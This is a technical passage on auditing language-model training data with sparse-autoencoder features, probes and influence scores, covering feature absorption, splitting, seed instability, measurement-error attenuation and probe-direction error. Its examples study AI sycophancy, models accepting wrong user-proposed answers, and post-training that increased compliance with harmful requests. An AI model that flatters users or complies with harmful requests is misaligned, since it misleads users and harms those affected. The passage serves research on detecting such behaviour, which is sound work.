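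*C²R* (2026) reports an absorption score of 0.20 for a standard dictionary on Gemma-2-2B. An extra training penalty cut the score to 0.06 without harming reconstruction. Absorption was no worse for rare letters than for common ones. More training data doesn't seem to help. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found that dictionaries trained on 5 to 50 million tokens often had less absorption than one trained on 500 million.

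These rates are hard to compare across papers because, as Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, point out, researchers use "absorption" for at least three different things. Their own theory concerns the opposite loss, in which a general feature such as "fruit" replaces the features for apple, banana and pear. Suppose $k$ fruits are present, each with the shared fruit direction plus its own part of length $\alpha$, and each non-zero entry costs $\lambda$. Separate features cost $\lambda k$ and leave no error. A single fruit feature costs $\lambda$ and leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The single feature is cheaper when

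$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With $\alpha^2 = 0.25$, the charge must reach 0.50 when two fruits are present but only 0.31 when five are. Specific concepts are therefore most at risk in texts that mention many related ones. The formula compares only two extreme dictionaries, and a trained dictionary can be a mix of both. In small simulations, trained autoencoders switched between the two at about the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings.

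### Splitting

A dictionary can also have several features for parts of a concept but none for the whole. Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words starting with a lower-case "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of separate features for commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general. It also notes that larger dictionaries split concepts more.

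Splitting a concept across several features does little harm if the auditor finds and combines them all. An auditor who stops at the first one can estimate the concept's effect per document accurately but still underestimate its total effect on the model. Suppose a feature fires on half of the documents with a concept and on no others, and all documents with the concept have the same effect. If 1 percent of documents have the concept, those the feature misses make up 0.5 percent of the comparison group, so the estimated effect per document is 0.5 percent too low. But the auditor attributes only about half of the total effect to the concept, because the feature misses half of its documents. If half of all documents have the concept, the estimate per document is also a third too low.

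### Thresholds and lost information

When a dictionary sets small readings to zero, which statisticians call censoring, a document with mild flattery in every sentence can score zero, while a document with one gushing sentence scores well above it. A regression on these scores can't recover the effect of small amounts of flattery, and a ranking places mildly flattering documents level with those that contain no flattery.

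In another common design, TopK, the autoencoder keeps a fixed number of the largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Whether it keeps a feature then depends on what else is in the text. It might keep the feature for a compliment in a short thank-you note but set it to zero when the same compliment appears in a dense technical answer, so the error depends on the kind of document.

Autoencoders that penalize the sum of the feature values also tend to make those values too small. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures this with the ratio of reconstructed to original magnitude, where 1 means no shrinkage. If every value were 80 percent of its correct size, a ranking would not change, but the slope of a regression on these values would be 25 percent too steep. Dividing the values by their standard deviation before the regression removes this error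 if the shrinkage is uniform.

A dictionary may miss part of a concept, because its reconstruction is imperfect and no feature registers what the reconstruction leaves out. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tested for lost information with artificial activations whose true features were known. The best type of autoencoder detected these features with an F1 of about 0.88, while logistic regression on the same activations reached 0.974. Single dictionary features therefore missed some of the information present in the activations.

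Real models show a similar gap. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had run on the front page. For each task, they compared five ordinary kinds of probe on the activations of Gemma-2-9B and picked the one that did best on validation data. They then repeated the selection with logistic regression on up to 128 dictionary features as an additional option. The dictionary probes were picked on 14 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered average test performance. Adding them brought no average gain when examples were few or classes were unbalanced, and they did no better than ordinary logistic regression when labels were wrong. On eight tasks with altered test texts, some in another language, ordinary logistic regression generalised better than the dictionary probes.

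The newer autoencoders in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) beat earlier ones on a standard benchmark but improved only marginally on the same 113 tasks. An auditor who relies on one named feature will probably get worse results than these, since Kantamneni and colleagues got better probes when they used more features.

### Different seeds, different features

The features in a dictionary depend partly on the random seed that sets the autoencoder's initial weights. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of dictionaries that differed only in the seed and matched each feature with a counterpart in the other dictionary. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same counterpart. In dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, 30 percent of the features were shared. For the smaller Pythia 160M, the figure was 42 percent,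 and with nine seeds, about 35 percent of a dictionary's features appeared in no other run. Many unmatched features had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, while its nearest counterpart in the other dictionary responded to fragments inside longer words.

More training data makes features more consistent between runs, although it didn't help with absorption. Ghosh and colleagues compared dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. The share of features that closely matched rose from 2 percent with 5 million tokens to 29 percent with 50 million. Reconstruction with 5 million tokens was already close to that of the 500-million-token dictionary, so an auditor can learn very little from good reconstruction about whether the features would reappear in another run.

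*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that different sets of concepts can produce exactly the same distribution of activations. Without further assumptions, even unlimited data isn't enough to distinguish them.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* makes the seed results look less worrying. According to Ghosh and colleagues' summary, the features that don't recur across seeds carry little information for reconstruction or prediction, and they cluster in small subspaces that do recur. Different runs would then recover the same plane, for example, but with different pairs of axes.

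This still matters for an audit. Suppose an outcome depends on one axis of such a plane, with a slope of 1. A dictionary whose axes are rotated by 45 degrees fits the outcome equally well (ignoring thresholds), but with a slope of 0.71 on each of two features. An auditor using the rotated dictionary would report two weaker causes where an auditor using the original axes would report one, and collecting more documents wouldn't make them agree.

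### Choosing the largest effect

Audits often regress an outcome on every feature in a dictionary and report the largest effects. Absorption can make these results misleading. If all flattery has the same effect, and a "praise for code" feature has absorbed part of a general flattery feature, a regression on both gives them equal slopes. A reader who sees only the labels may conclude that talk about code makes the model sycophantic.

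Sampling noise also inflates the largest estimated effects, and the inflation grows with the number of features. Suppose 16,384 features have no effect, and an auditor estimates each effect with an independent error whose standard deviation is 1. The largest estimate will average about 4.0, compared with about 2.1 if there were only 32 features. When an auditor ranks features by estimated effect, the top feature is therefore there partly because its error happened to be large and positive.

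The largest estimate also tends to be too large when the effects are real. If true effects follow a normal distribution centered on zero, with the same standard deviation as the errors, the best guess for a feature's true effect is half its estimate. The largest of the 16,384 estimates would then be about 5.6 error standard deviations, and the true effect of that feature would be about 2.8.

A stricter significance test keeps out most features with no effect, but the estimated effects of the features that pass are still exaggerated. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed false-alarm rate by the number of tests, would require an estimate of about 4.7 here. A feature with a true effect of 4 would pass about one time in four, with an average estimate of 5.3 when it does. Picking the feature on half of the documents and estimating its effect on the other half removes this bias.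 It doesn't fix blind spots or a wrong name, because the feature has those problems in both halves.

### Two audits of preference data

Movva and colleagues studied seven datasets in which people, or in some cases models, had chosen the better of two answers. They trained dictionaries on the difference between the two answers' text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a whole text. Each dictionary had only 32 features, with about four active per pair. They chose this size because larger dictionaries gave more redundant and less interpretable features and hardly improved predictions. For each feature, they then ran a separate logistic regression that predicted the preferred answer from that feature and the difference in length between the answers.

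The results differed between datasets. In LMArena, where members of the public compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, engaging with violent or illegal requests lowered the predicted win rate by 14 points.

On average, the features improved on guessing by 67 percent as much as a fine-tuned reward model did. For one dataset, some annotators had explained their choices in writing. Of those explanations, 60 percent matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33 percent for randomly chosen inactive features. Three outside researchers reviewed 47 predictive features and rated all of them interpretable and 41 helpful.

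In the most direct test, the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the 1,000 LMArena pairs with the highest values of the refusal feature, then retrained a reward model. The model trained on the original data got 8.9 percent of safety questions right, where guessing gives 25 percent. The one trained on the swapped data got 46.2 percent, with no clear loss elsewhere. This is good evidence about the top of the refusal feature's range, where a feature's name tends to fit best, but weak evidence about its middling values.

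Movva and colleagues call their effects correlations. In one dataset, answers that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, although three quarters of the annotators placed themselves at the political centre or left. The example conversations suggested that this was because sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. The feature's name was accurate, but it was wrong to read the effect as a dislike of sustainability.

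Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried to predict what a model would learn from the preference dataset Dolci before training on it. They trained dictionaries on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and grouped features that tended to fire together, so that a split concept would fall into one cluster. For groups of similar examples, they compared how often each cluster appeared in accepted and rejected answers. Then they trained the model and measured how its own answers had changed. The predictions accounted for 90 percent of the variation in these changes, while a version that started from particular kinds of prompt accounted for 58 percent.

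The researchers measured both the prediction and the change with the same dictionary, so the 90 percent figure is not fully independent evidence. If a "refusal" cluster really tracked apologetic wording, the prediction and the measured change could agree perfectly and both be wrong about refusals. Separate safety benchmarks are more convincing, and they also showed that the model complied with more harmful requests after training, as the dictionary features had indicated.

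Bhalla and colleagues guarded against chance findings by keeping an effect only if it had the same sign in both halves of the data. This removes many small effects but hardly any large flukes. If the halves are equal and the errors are normal, an estimate that is 4 standard errors from zero purely because of noise has the same sign in both halves more than 99.9 percent of the time. Their comparison with the trained model is a much stronger check.

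Bhalla and colleagues also used features to stop the model from picking up formatting habits such as bold text and emoji. Filtering and reward changes based on dictionary features affected the other habits less than those based on linear probes, but they also reduced overall formatting less. The researchers suspect that feature splitting explains the smaller reduction. If one feature covers bold text in Markdown and another covers it in LaTeX, acting on one doesn't affect the other. For four narrower behaviours, including flattery in answers about physics, the best intervention of any kind lowered the average rate, but only the reduction in invented web links was statistically reliable.

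### Finding concepts that nobody labelled

Neither audit required choosing in advance which concepts to look for. Bhalla and colleagues found examples that taught the model to recognise which benchmark a question came from, and few auditors would have thought to build a probe for that. Movva and colleagues found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as an earlier method that prompts a language model to propose them. The earlier method also missed LMArena's preference for unsafe answers.

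Simpler tools may be able to do some of what dictionary features do. Kantamneni and colleagues at first thought that dictionary features were especially good at exposing spurious correlations and bad labels in datasets, but they got similar results with ordinary baselines.

A flawed feature is still much better suited to discovery than to measurement. A flattery feature that misses every code review can still lead an auditor to flattery in other documents. The auditor can then label examples, including code reviews, and fit a probe to them. Peng and colleagues similarly recommend using sparse autoencoders to find unknown concepts and other methods to act on known ones.

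## How much does a noisy concept score shrink an estimated effect?

When an auditor regresses a behaviour change or an influence score on concept scores, random error in the concept scores makes the slope too small on average, and scoring more documents doesn't correct this.

### Attenuation

Let $X$ be the true amount of the concept in a document, $W$ its score and $Y$ the outcome:

$$W = X + e, \qquad Y = a + \beta X + u.$$

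Suppose the error $e$ is classical, which means that it averages zero and is unrelated to both $X$ and $u$. The slope of a least-squares line is the covariance of $W$ and $Y$ divided by the variance of $W$. The error adds nothing to the covariance, but it does add to the variance, so with many documents the slope approaches

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(W,Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(W)} = \beta \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(e)} = \beta\lambda.$$

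The fraction $\lambda$ is the reliability of the score, and the shrinkage is called attenuation. On a scatter plot, the error spreads the points horizontally but not vertically, so the best-fitting line is flatter.

Small errors shrink the estimated slope only slightly. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (Ting, 2025), which studies the problem in astronomy, gives some typical cases. If the error's standard deviation is a tenth of the spread of the true values, the slope is 1 percent too low. At a third, it is 10 percent too low, and when the two are equal, it is 50 percent too low.

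The formula doesn't include the number of documents, so adding documents doesn't correct the shrinkage. If the true effect is 1 and the reliability is 0.6, a large enough dataset gives an estimate of 0.60 with a very narrow confidence interval that excludes 1.

Attenuation also distorts comparisons between concepts. Suppose flattery and hedging have the same effect on a model, but the flattery scores have a reliability $\lambda$ of 0.9 and the hedging scores 0.4. Separate regressions would then make the effect of flattery look more than twice as large. Dividing each score by its standard deviation reduces this distortion but doesn't remove it, because the slope per standard deviation is multiplied by $\sqrt{\lambda}$ instead of $\lambda$.

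A probe's reliability depends on how much the true concept varies in the dataset. If the probe's error variance is 1, its reliability is 0.8 in a dataset where the concept's variance is 4, but 0.5 in one where the concept's variance is 1.

### Noise in the outcome

An influence score is a rough estimate of what retraining would show. If its errors are unrelated to the concept score, they become part of $u$. They make the slope less precise but add no bias beyond the attenuation caused by noise in the concept score.

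Correlations are different, because a correlation divides the covariance by the standard deviations of both variables. Independent noise in either one shrinks it:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\lambda_W \lambda_Y}.$$

With reliabilities of 0.6 for the concept score and 0.5 for the influence score, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.44.

*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measured how much irrelevant context changed each language model's performance on each question, and found that these changes were almost uncorrelated between models. It used this formula to check whether noise could explain the result. On the exam-style benchmark MMLU-Pro, the measurements had a reliability of at least 0.75 for all eight models, so noise could have shrunk a correlation between two models by at most a quarter. The near-zero correlations therefore reflected a real difference between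 the models. An auditor who finds that concept scores barely correlate with influence scores needs to know the reliability of both before deciding that the concept doesn't matter.

### Yes-or-no flags

Many audits replace the score with a flag. Let $T$ be 1 if a document really carries the concept and 0 otherwise, and suppose that carrying it raises the outcome by $\beta$. If the flag's errors are non-differential, flagged and unflagged documents differ in average outcome only because different shares of them carry the concept. The estimated effect is therefore

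$$\beta \times \left[P(\text{concept} \mid \text{flagged}) - P(\text{concept} \mid \text{not flagged})\right].$$

In the running example, the probe flags 900 of the 1,000 documents with the concept and 4,950 of the 99,000 without it. The concept is present in 15.4 percent of the 5,850 flagged documents and 0.1 percent of the rest. The estimated effect is therefore only 0.154 − 0.001 = 0.153 times the true effect, even though the probe classifies about 95 percent of documents correctly.

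The same probe does much better when the concept is common:

| Share of documents with the concept | Share among flagged documents | Share among unflagged documents | Fraction of the true effect recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.154 | 0.001 | 0.15 |
| 10% | 0.667 | 0.012 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.947 | 0.095 | 0.85 |

For a rare concept, false alarms cause nearly all the shrinkage. If the probe caught all 1,000 documents with the concept but still flagged 5 percent of the others, the factor would rise only to 0.17. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5 percent, while still missing 100 of the 1,000, would raise it to 0.64.

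*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026), a study of regressions on labels from language models, traces the yes-or-no result to the economist Dennis Aigner, who published it in 1973. Social scientists now encounter it often because they use language models to label texts. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) warns that labels that are more than 90 percent accurate can still bias a regression substantially. Combining several labels by majority vote may reduce the number of errors, but the remaining errors can still cause bias.

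The shrunken estimate is suitable for predicting an outcome from the noisy variable, but it understates the effect of changing the true variable (Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2017, *Causal Dantzig*). In the running example, an average flagged document raises the outcome by $0.153\beta$ more than an average unflagged one. If effects add up, multiplying this by the 5,850 flagged documents gives $894\beta$, close to the true total of $1{,}000\beta$. The auditor would be roughly right about the concept's total contribution but would underestimate the effect of one flattering document by a factor of 6.5.

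### When concepts occur together

An auditor may try to separate the effects of two concepts by putting both into one regression. Suppose flattery affects the outcome and politeness doesn't, but polite documents tend to be flattering. The flattery score has a reliability of 0.6, and the auditor measures politeness exactly. Both measured variables have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.6.

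With an exact measure of flattery, the regression would give flattery the full effect $\beta$ and politeness none. With the noisy score, it gives each of them $0.375\beta$. The two estimates are equal because, in this example, the noisy flattery score and the politeness measure have the same variance and the same covariance with the outcome, $0.6\beta$.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, prove a general version of this result. With both variables scaled as above, and $r$ for the observed correlation between them, it becomes

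$$\tilde\lambda = \frac{\lambda - r^2}{1 - r^2}, \qquad b_{\text{flattery}} = \tilde\lambda\,\beta, \qquad b_{\text{politeness}} = (1-\tilde\lambda)\,r\,\beta.$$

The partial reliability, $\tilde\lambda$, is lower than the ordinary reliability because controlling for politeness removes the part of the flattery score that politeness predicts. That part is all signal, since the error is unrelated to politeness, so the remaining score has less signal but the same amount of noise. Here, the partial reliability is (0.6 − 0.36)/(1 − 0.36) = 0.375.

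Under these formulas, the harmless concept gets the larger coefficient whenever the observed correlation exceeds the reliability. At a correlation of 0.7, flattery would get $0.22\beta$ and politeness $0.55\beta$, so an auditor might remove polite documents and keep flattering ones.

The problem also arises when the noisy variable is a control. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with ice cream sales and swimming pool drownings, which both rise on hot days. In one simulated summer of 120 days, sales and drownings had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, reduced it only to 0.33. In 92 percent of 10,000 such simulations, ice cream sales appeared to have their own statistically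 significant relationship with drownings.

False findings of this kind become more common as the sample grows, because a larger sample makes it easier to detect an effect that has been attributed to the wrong variable. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often this would happen when a control fully explains a relationship and both variables are equally noisy. With 120 observations, a reliability of 0.8 and underlying correlations of 0.5, a test with a nominal 5 percent error rate gave a false positive 9 percent of the time. With 30,000 observations and weaker correlations of 0.2, the rate was 25 percent, and it rose to 76 percent when the reliability was 0.4. False positives are usually most common at reliabilities between 0.3 and 0.7. At lower reliabilities, the noise makes almost any effect hard to detect, including the false one.

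### An application to language models

Kawada and Kellis needed the partial-reliability formula for a study of when language models accept a wrong answer that a user or a tool proposes. Only some of the wrong answers to their arithmetic problems had the correct last digit. The last digit of a sum or product is easy to check, so a model that used this check would accept fewer answers with the wrong last digit.

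Models already gave higher log-probabilities to the answers with the correct last digit, by 3.65 to 6.47 units, which could also explain the result. The researchers therefore controlled for what they call support, the log-probability that a model gave to an answer before anyone proposed it.

Support was a noisy measure of plausibility. The researchers compared it with two estimates from the language model's sampled answers, using a statistical model in which all three reflect one underlying quantity. Support's loading on that quantity ranged from 0.38 to 0.58 across language models, and the researchers treat these loadings as reliabilities. If the loadings are standardised, the reliability as defined here is their square, which would be 0.14 to 0.34.

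Even if the exact reliability is unknown, the formula gives the direction of the bias. Models accept answers with more support more often, and answers with the correct last digit have more support. Noise in the support measure therefore causes some of the effect of support to be attributed to the last digit, which makes models appear to check that digit more than they do. Kawada and Kellis prove that the bias has the same direction in the logistic regressions they used. This noise can't reduce a real checking effect to zero, so the estimate of 0.00 for Llama-3.1-8B is good evidence that this model ignores the last digit.

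The positive estimates for two Gemma models, 0.94 and 1.41, are harder to interpret. With illustrative values close to those in the study (a fitted support coefficient of 0.1, a partial reliability of 0.4 and a support gap of 4), the linear formula gives a false last-digit effect of 0.6, which is not much smaller than the lower estimate.

An experiment that doesn't depend on the noisy control gives better evidence for Gemma. Pushing the smaller Gemma model's activations increasingly hard along a direction that separates answers with correct and incorrect last digits raised its acceptance rate from 37 to 53 percent. Pushing along a random direction changed the rate by 1.5 percentage points. The same experiment hardly affected Llama-3.1-8B.

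This study is a rare case in which researchers measured the noise in an explanatory variable taken from a language model and worked out how it affected their conclusions. The variable was a log-probability, however, so its reliability figures don't show how reliable concept probes are.

### Curved relationships and neural networks

A more flexible model doesn't remove attenuation. Ting trained a neural network with more than 4,000 parameters on 1,000 noisy values of $x$, where the true relationship was $y = 2x$. When the noise was as large as the spread of the true values, the predictions of both the network and a straight-line fit covered only half the correct range. Penalizing large weights, which reduces overfitting, made no difference.

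If the true relationship is curved, no simple formula gives the amount of shrinkage. Keogh and White note that classical error makes a curved relationship look straighter. For example, if flattery only changes a model's behaviour above a certain dose, a regression on noisy scores will show a gradual rise that begins below that dose. Similarly, Kawada and Kellis note that noise in their measure of a model's competence at a problem makes a test for an effect more conservative, but can also move the point at which a proposed answer stops helping and starts to hurt. A safe dose that an auditor reads off such a curve may therefore be wrong.

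Ting's remedy estimates every true value together with the network's weights. It requires knowing the size of the errors in both $x$ and $y$, and it works best when the error in $x$ is less than about half the spread of the true values.

### Errors that inflate or reverse an effect

An estimate from noisy scores is a safe lower bound on the true effect only if the error is classical, or at least non-differential for a flag, and the regression includes no correlated concepts.

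Consider again the probe built from flattering examples full of exclamation marks, which gives exclamation marks three quarters of the weight of flattery. Suppose that flattery $X$ and exclamation marks $S$ are unrelated in the training data and each have a variance of 1. The score is $W = X + 0.75S + e$, and enough random noise brings its variance to 2. If flattery has an effect $\beta$ and exclamation marks have an effect $\gamma$, the slope is

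$$\frac{\beta + 0.75\gamma}{2}.$$

If exclamation marks have no effect of their own, they act as extra noise and the slope is half the true effect. If $\gamma = 2\beta$, the slope is $1.25\beta$, which is too large. If $\gamma = -2\beta$, the slope is $-0.25\beta$, so flattery appears to reduce the behaviour when it actually increases it. If flattery has no effect, the slope is $0.375\gamma$, and the auditor wrongly attributes the behaviour to flattery.

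Auditors can create this problem by using the same probe to compute both the concept score and the outcome. If the outcome is an influence score whose target is that probe's direction, exclamation marks can raise both scores. The regression may then show a strong relationship even if the probe barely measures flattery.

Farahat documents differential error in real data, although the labels came from a language model rather than a probe. A 7-billion-parameter model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not, and Farahat regressed log salary on the label. The estimated coefficient was 0.086, or about 9 percent higher pay for remote jobs. After a correction based on reading a sample of postings, the estimate rose to 0.14, or about 15 percent.

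The usual check, reading only the flagged postings, would have found very few mistakes, because the false-positive rate was below 1 percent in every group of similar postings. But the model missed 55 percent of the remote jobs, and the ones it missed paid about 8 percent more than similar ones it caught. It tended to catch short postings that mentioned remote work at the top and miss long postings that mentioned it once, and long postings are usually for better-paid jobs.

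Farahat then kept the number of misses the same but chose them at random, which removed about two thirds of the bias. Most of the bias therefore came from which postings the model missed. More data didn't help, and in 200 resamples the size of the full dataset, the ordinary 95 percent confidence interval never contained the corrected value.

Probes that average activations over a whole document have a similar weakness, since a short flattering passage barely changes the average of a long text. If long documents also have larger influence scores, the probe will miss the most influential flattery and the estimate will be too low. But a probe that catches only blatant flattery will give too high an estimate if blatant flattery influences the model more than mild flattery does.

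Farahat's results also show that a single slope can hide differences between documents. The corrected pay gap was 0.14 for jobs that were in fact remote, but making the other jobs remote would raise their pay by an estimated 0.21. An ordinary regression slope is a weighted average of these two effects, with more weight on the effect for the smaller group. When a concept is rare, the slope therefore mostly reflects the concept's effect in documents that already carry it, and provides little information about the effect of adding it to other documents.

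### Calibrated probabilities

One way to avoid attenuation is to turn the score into a calibrated probability, so that, for example, 20 percent of the documents with a probability of 0.2 carry the concept. If $p$ is the probability, then $T = p + U$, where the error $U$ averages zero at every value of $p$. Statisticians call this Berkson error. *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses* (2022) gives the example of occupational health studies that assign every worker the average exposure of their job group.

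A score with classical error varies more than the truth, while a score with Berkson error varies less. If the error is also non-differential, the average outcome at each value of $p$ is

$$E[Y \mid p] = a + \beta\,E[T \mid p] = a + \beta p,$$

so the slope on $p$ is the true effect. In the running example, the auditor would replace the flags 1 and 0 with the probabilities 0.154 and 0.001. The difference in average outcome is still $0.153\beta$, but it now corresponds to a difference of 0.153 in the explanatory variable, and the slope is $\beta$. The standard error grows by the same factor of 6.5, because calibration corrects the scale of the estimate without adding information.

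Converting good probabilities back into flags shrinks the estimated effect again. Kurbucz (2026), in *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding*, simulated data with a true effect of 1. The probabilities gave an estimate of 1.001, while flags for every case with a probability above 0.5 gave 0.251. Kurbucz's formula, which uses only the probabilities and any control variables, predicted 0.248 for the flags. An auditor with calibrated probabilities can therefore calculate how much a cut-off will shrink the effect before looking at any outcomes.

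However, the probabilities must be calibrated for the training data under audit. Suppose the auditor calibrates the probe in the running example on a test set in which half the documents carry the concept. Flagged documents then get a probability of 0.947 and unflagged ones 0.095. If only 1 percent of the training documents carry the concept, the slope estimated with these probabilities is 0.153/0.852, or 18 percent of the true effect, which is hardly better than with the flags.

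If the regression includes control variables, such as document length, the probabilities must also be right at every value of those variables. Probabilities that are correct on average but too low for long documents don't meet this condition, and Kurbucz notes that common calibration methods aim only for correctness on average. The suggested check is to take documents with known labels and predict the label from the probability and the controls together. If the controls still help to predict the label, the condition fails. Controlling for everything that went into the probability is also a mistake. A probe's score depends only on the document's activation, so a regression that fully controls for the activation leaves no variation in the score to estimate an effect from.

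Calibration also can't correct differential error, and may make the estimate worse. In the exclamation-mark example, the best linear prediction of flattery from the score is half the score, so replacing the score with that prediction doubles the slope. This gives the correct $\beta$ if exclamation marks have no effect of their own. But if $\gamma = 2\beta$, the estimate rises from $1.25\beta$ to $2.5\beta$.

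## How does an error in the probe direction enter an influence score?

When a probe is the target of an influence calculation, an error in its direction affects the score of every document. The size of the effect depends on how the documents differ and on the shape of the model's loss.

### From a test answer to a concept

An ordinary influence function usually takes the loss on a test answer as its measure of behaviour. That loss depends on every word of the answer, so a training document can score highly because it shares incidental words with the answer. Kowal and colleagues replace the loss with the probe's reading of a test text $x'$:

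$$\phi(\theta) = w^{\top} h(x';\theta)$$

Here $w$ is the probe direction and $h(x';\theta)$ is the activation of the test text at one layer, which depends on the model's weights $\theta$. Let $J(x')$ be the Jacobian, the table of how much each number in the activation changes when each weight changes. By the chain rule, the gradient of $\phi$ is $J(x')^{\top} w$, and the influence function becomes

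$$I_w(z) = -\,w^{\top} J(x')\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z).$$

Kowal and colleagues leave out the minus sign. With the minus sign, a positive score means that giving document $z$ more weight in training would raise the test text's concept score.

Everything to the right of $w^{\top}$ can be collected into one vector:

$$I_w(z) = w^{\top} g(z), \qquad g(z) = -J(x')\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z).$$

The inverse Hessian and the loss gradient give the shift in the weights, and the Jacobian converts this into a shift in the test text's activation. The vector $g(z)$ is the predicted change in that activation, and the probe only projects this change onto its direction. With several test texts, an auditor averages their $g(z)$ vectors.

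### Shortcuts

Computing $g(z)$ requires a gradient for every training document and an approximate inverse Hessian. Kowal and colleagues show that, under some strong assumptions, one can derive scores from it that need less compute.

They start by setting $H$ to the identity matrix, as if the loss curved equally in every direction. Only weights up to the probe's layer then matter, because later weights can't change an activation that the model has already computed. For those earlier weights, the loss gradient is $J(z)^{\top}\nabla_h L(z)$, where $\nabla_h L(z)$ describes how the loss on document $z$ changes with the document's own activation. This gives

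$$I_w(z) \approx -\,w^{\top} M\, \nabla_h L(z), \qquad M = J(x')\,J(z)^{\top}.$$

The matrix $M$ describes how a weight change that moves the training document's activation also moves the test text's activation. Setting $M$ to the identity as well leaves $-w^{\top}\nabla_h L(z)$, and the test text drops out of the formula. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also use gradients in activation space in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, because they consider gradients over the weights noisy and compute-intensive.

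The next step is a heuristic. The loss falls when the activation moves against its gradient. Kowal and colleagues take this movement to run roughly from the activation of the model's own answer $y'$ to the activation of the training answer $y$. Substituting that difference gives a score called projection difference, which earlier work on persona vectors had introduced:

$$w^{\top}\left[h(x,y) - h(x,y')\right].$$

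Dropping the model's own answer leaves the projection $w^{\top}h(x,y)$, which is the document's ordinary concept score. Kowal and colleagues call it Vector Filter.

Comparing a training answer with the model's own answer matters when the model already shows the behaviour. Suppose a training answer has a flattery score of 3 and the model's own answer to the same prompt also scores 3. The projection difference is zero, and training on that answer probably teaches little flattery. A training answer that scores 2 where the model's own would have scored 0 teaches more, but plain projection ranks it below the first.

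Kowal and colleagues timed the four scores on 1,000 examples:

| Score | Formula | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary influence function | $-\nabla_\theta\phi^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z)$, with a test loss as $\phi$ | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | $w^{\top}g(z)$ | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | $w^{\top}[h(x,y)-h(x,y')]$ | 142 |
| Plain projection | $w^{\top}h(x,y)$ | 57 |

The times for the top two rows don't include the time needed to estimate the inverse Hessian. Projection difference is slower than plain projection mainly because the model must generate its own answer to every prompt.

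Kowal and colleagues describe the simplified scores, which replace $H$ and $M$ with identity matrices, as first-order approximations of Concept Influence. This replacement does not guarantee what the phrase suggests, which is that the error becomes small under known conditions, as in a Taylor series. We therefore need experiments to determine whether the simplified scores are good enough.

### What a tilted probe measures

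All three probe-based scores are linear in $w$. Let $u$ be the true concept direction and $w$ the estimated one, both of length 1, with cosine $c$ between them. Then $w$ consists of a part along $u$ and a part along some perpendicular direction $n$, also of length 1:

$$w = c\,u + \sqrt{1-c^2}\;n, \qquad I_w(z) = c\,I_u(z) + \sqrt{1-c^2}\;I_n(z).$$

The auditor gets $c$ times the true influence plus $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ times the document's influence on something else.

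When the probe direction is tilted, every document's score partly measures the same unwanted feature. Averaging over a thousand documents would largely cancel independent errors, but it doesn't cancel this shared one. For example, if the documents from one source all push the model toward exclamation marks, and the probe partly measures exclamation marks, that source's average score is too high however many documents it contains. Averaging over more test texts doesn't help either, because every score uses the same $w$. The error changes only when the auditor rebuilds the probe from different examples or by a different method.

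Multiplying every score by $c$ doesn't change their ranking, so any reordering comes from the perpendicular part. The earlier probe trained on flattering texts full of exclamation marks has a cosine of 0.8 with flattery. Suppose document A has an influence of 1 on flattery and none on exclamation marks, while document B has 0.4 on flattery and 1 on exclamation marks. A scores 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and B scores 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.92, so an auditor would remove B first, even though A has more influence on flattery.

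How badly a tilt scrambles the whole ranking depends on how much the documents differ in each kind of influence. Let $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_n$ be the standard deviations of $I_u$ and $I_n$ across documents, and suppose that the two are uncorrelated. The correlation between the auditor's scores and the true influence is

$$\frac{c\,\sigma_u}{\sqrt{c^2\sigma_u^2 + (1-c^2)\,\sigma_n^2}}.$$

| Cosine with the true direction | $\sigma_n = 0.1\,\sigma_u$ | $\sigma_n = \sigma_u$ | $\sigma_n = 2\,\sigma_u$ |
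|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

The two cosines come from the earlier example with 100 and 1,000 texts per class. A probe 66 degrees away from the concept can still rank documents almost perfectly if they hardly differ in their influence on the wrong part of the probe direction.

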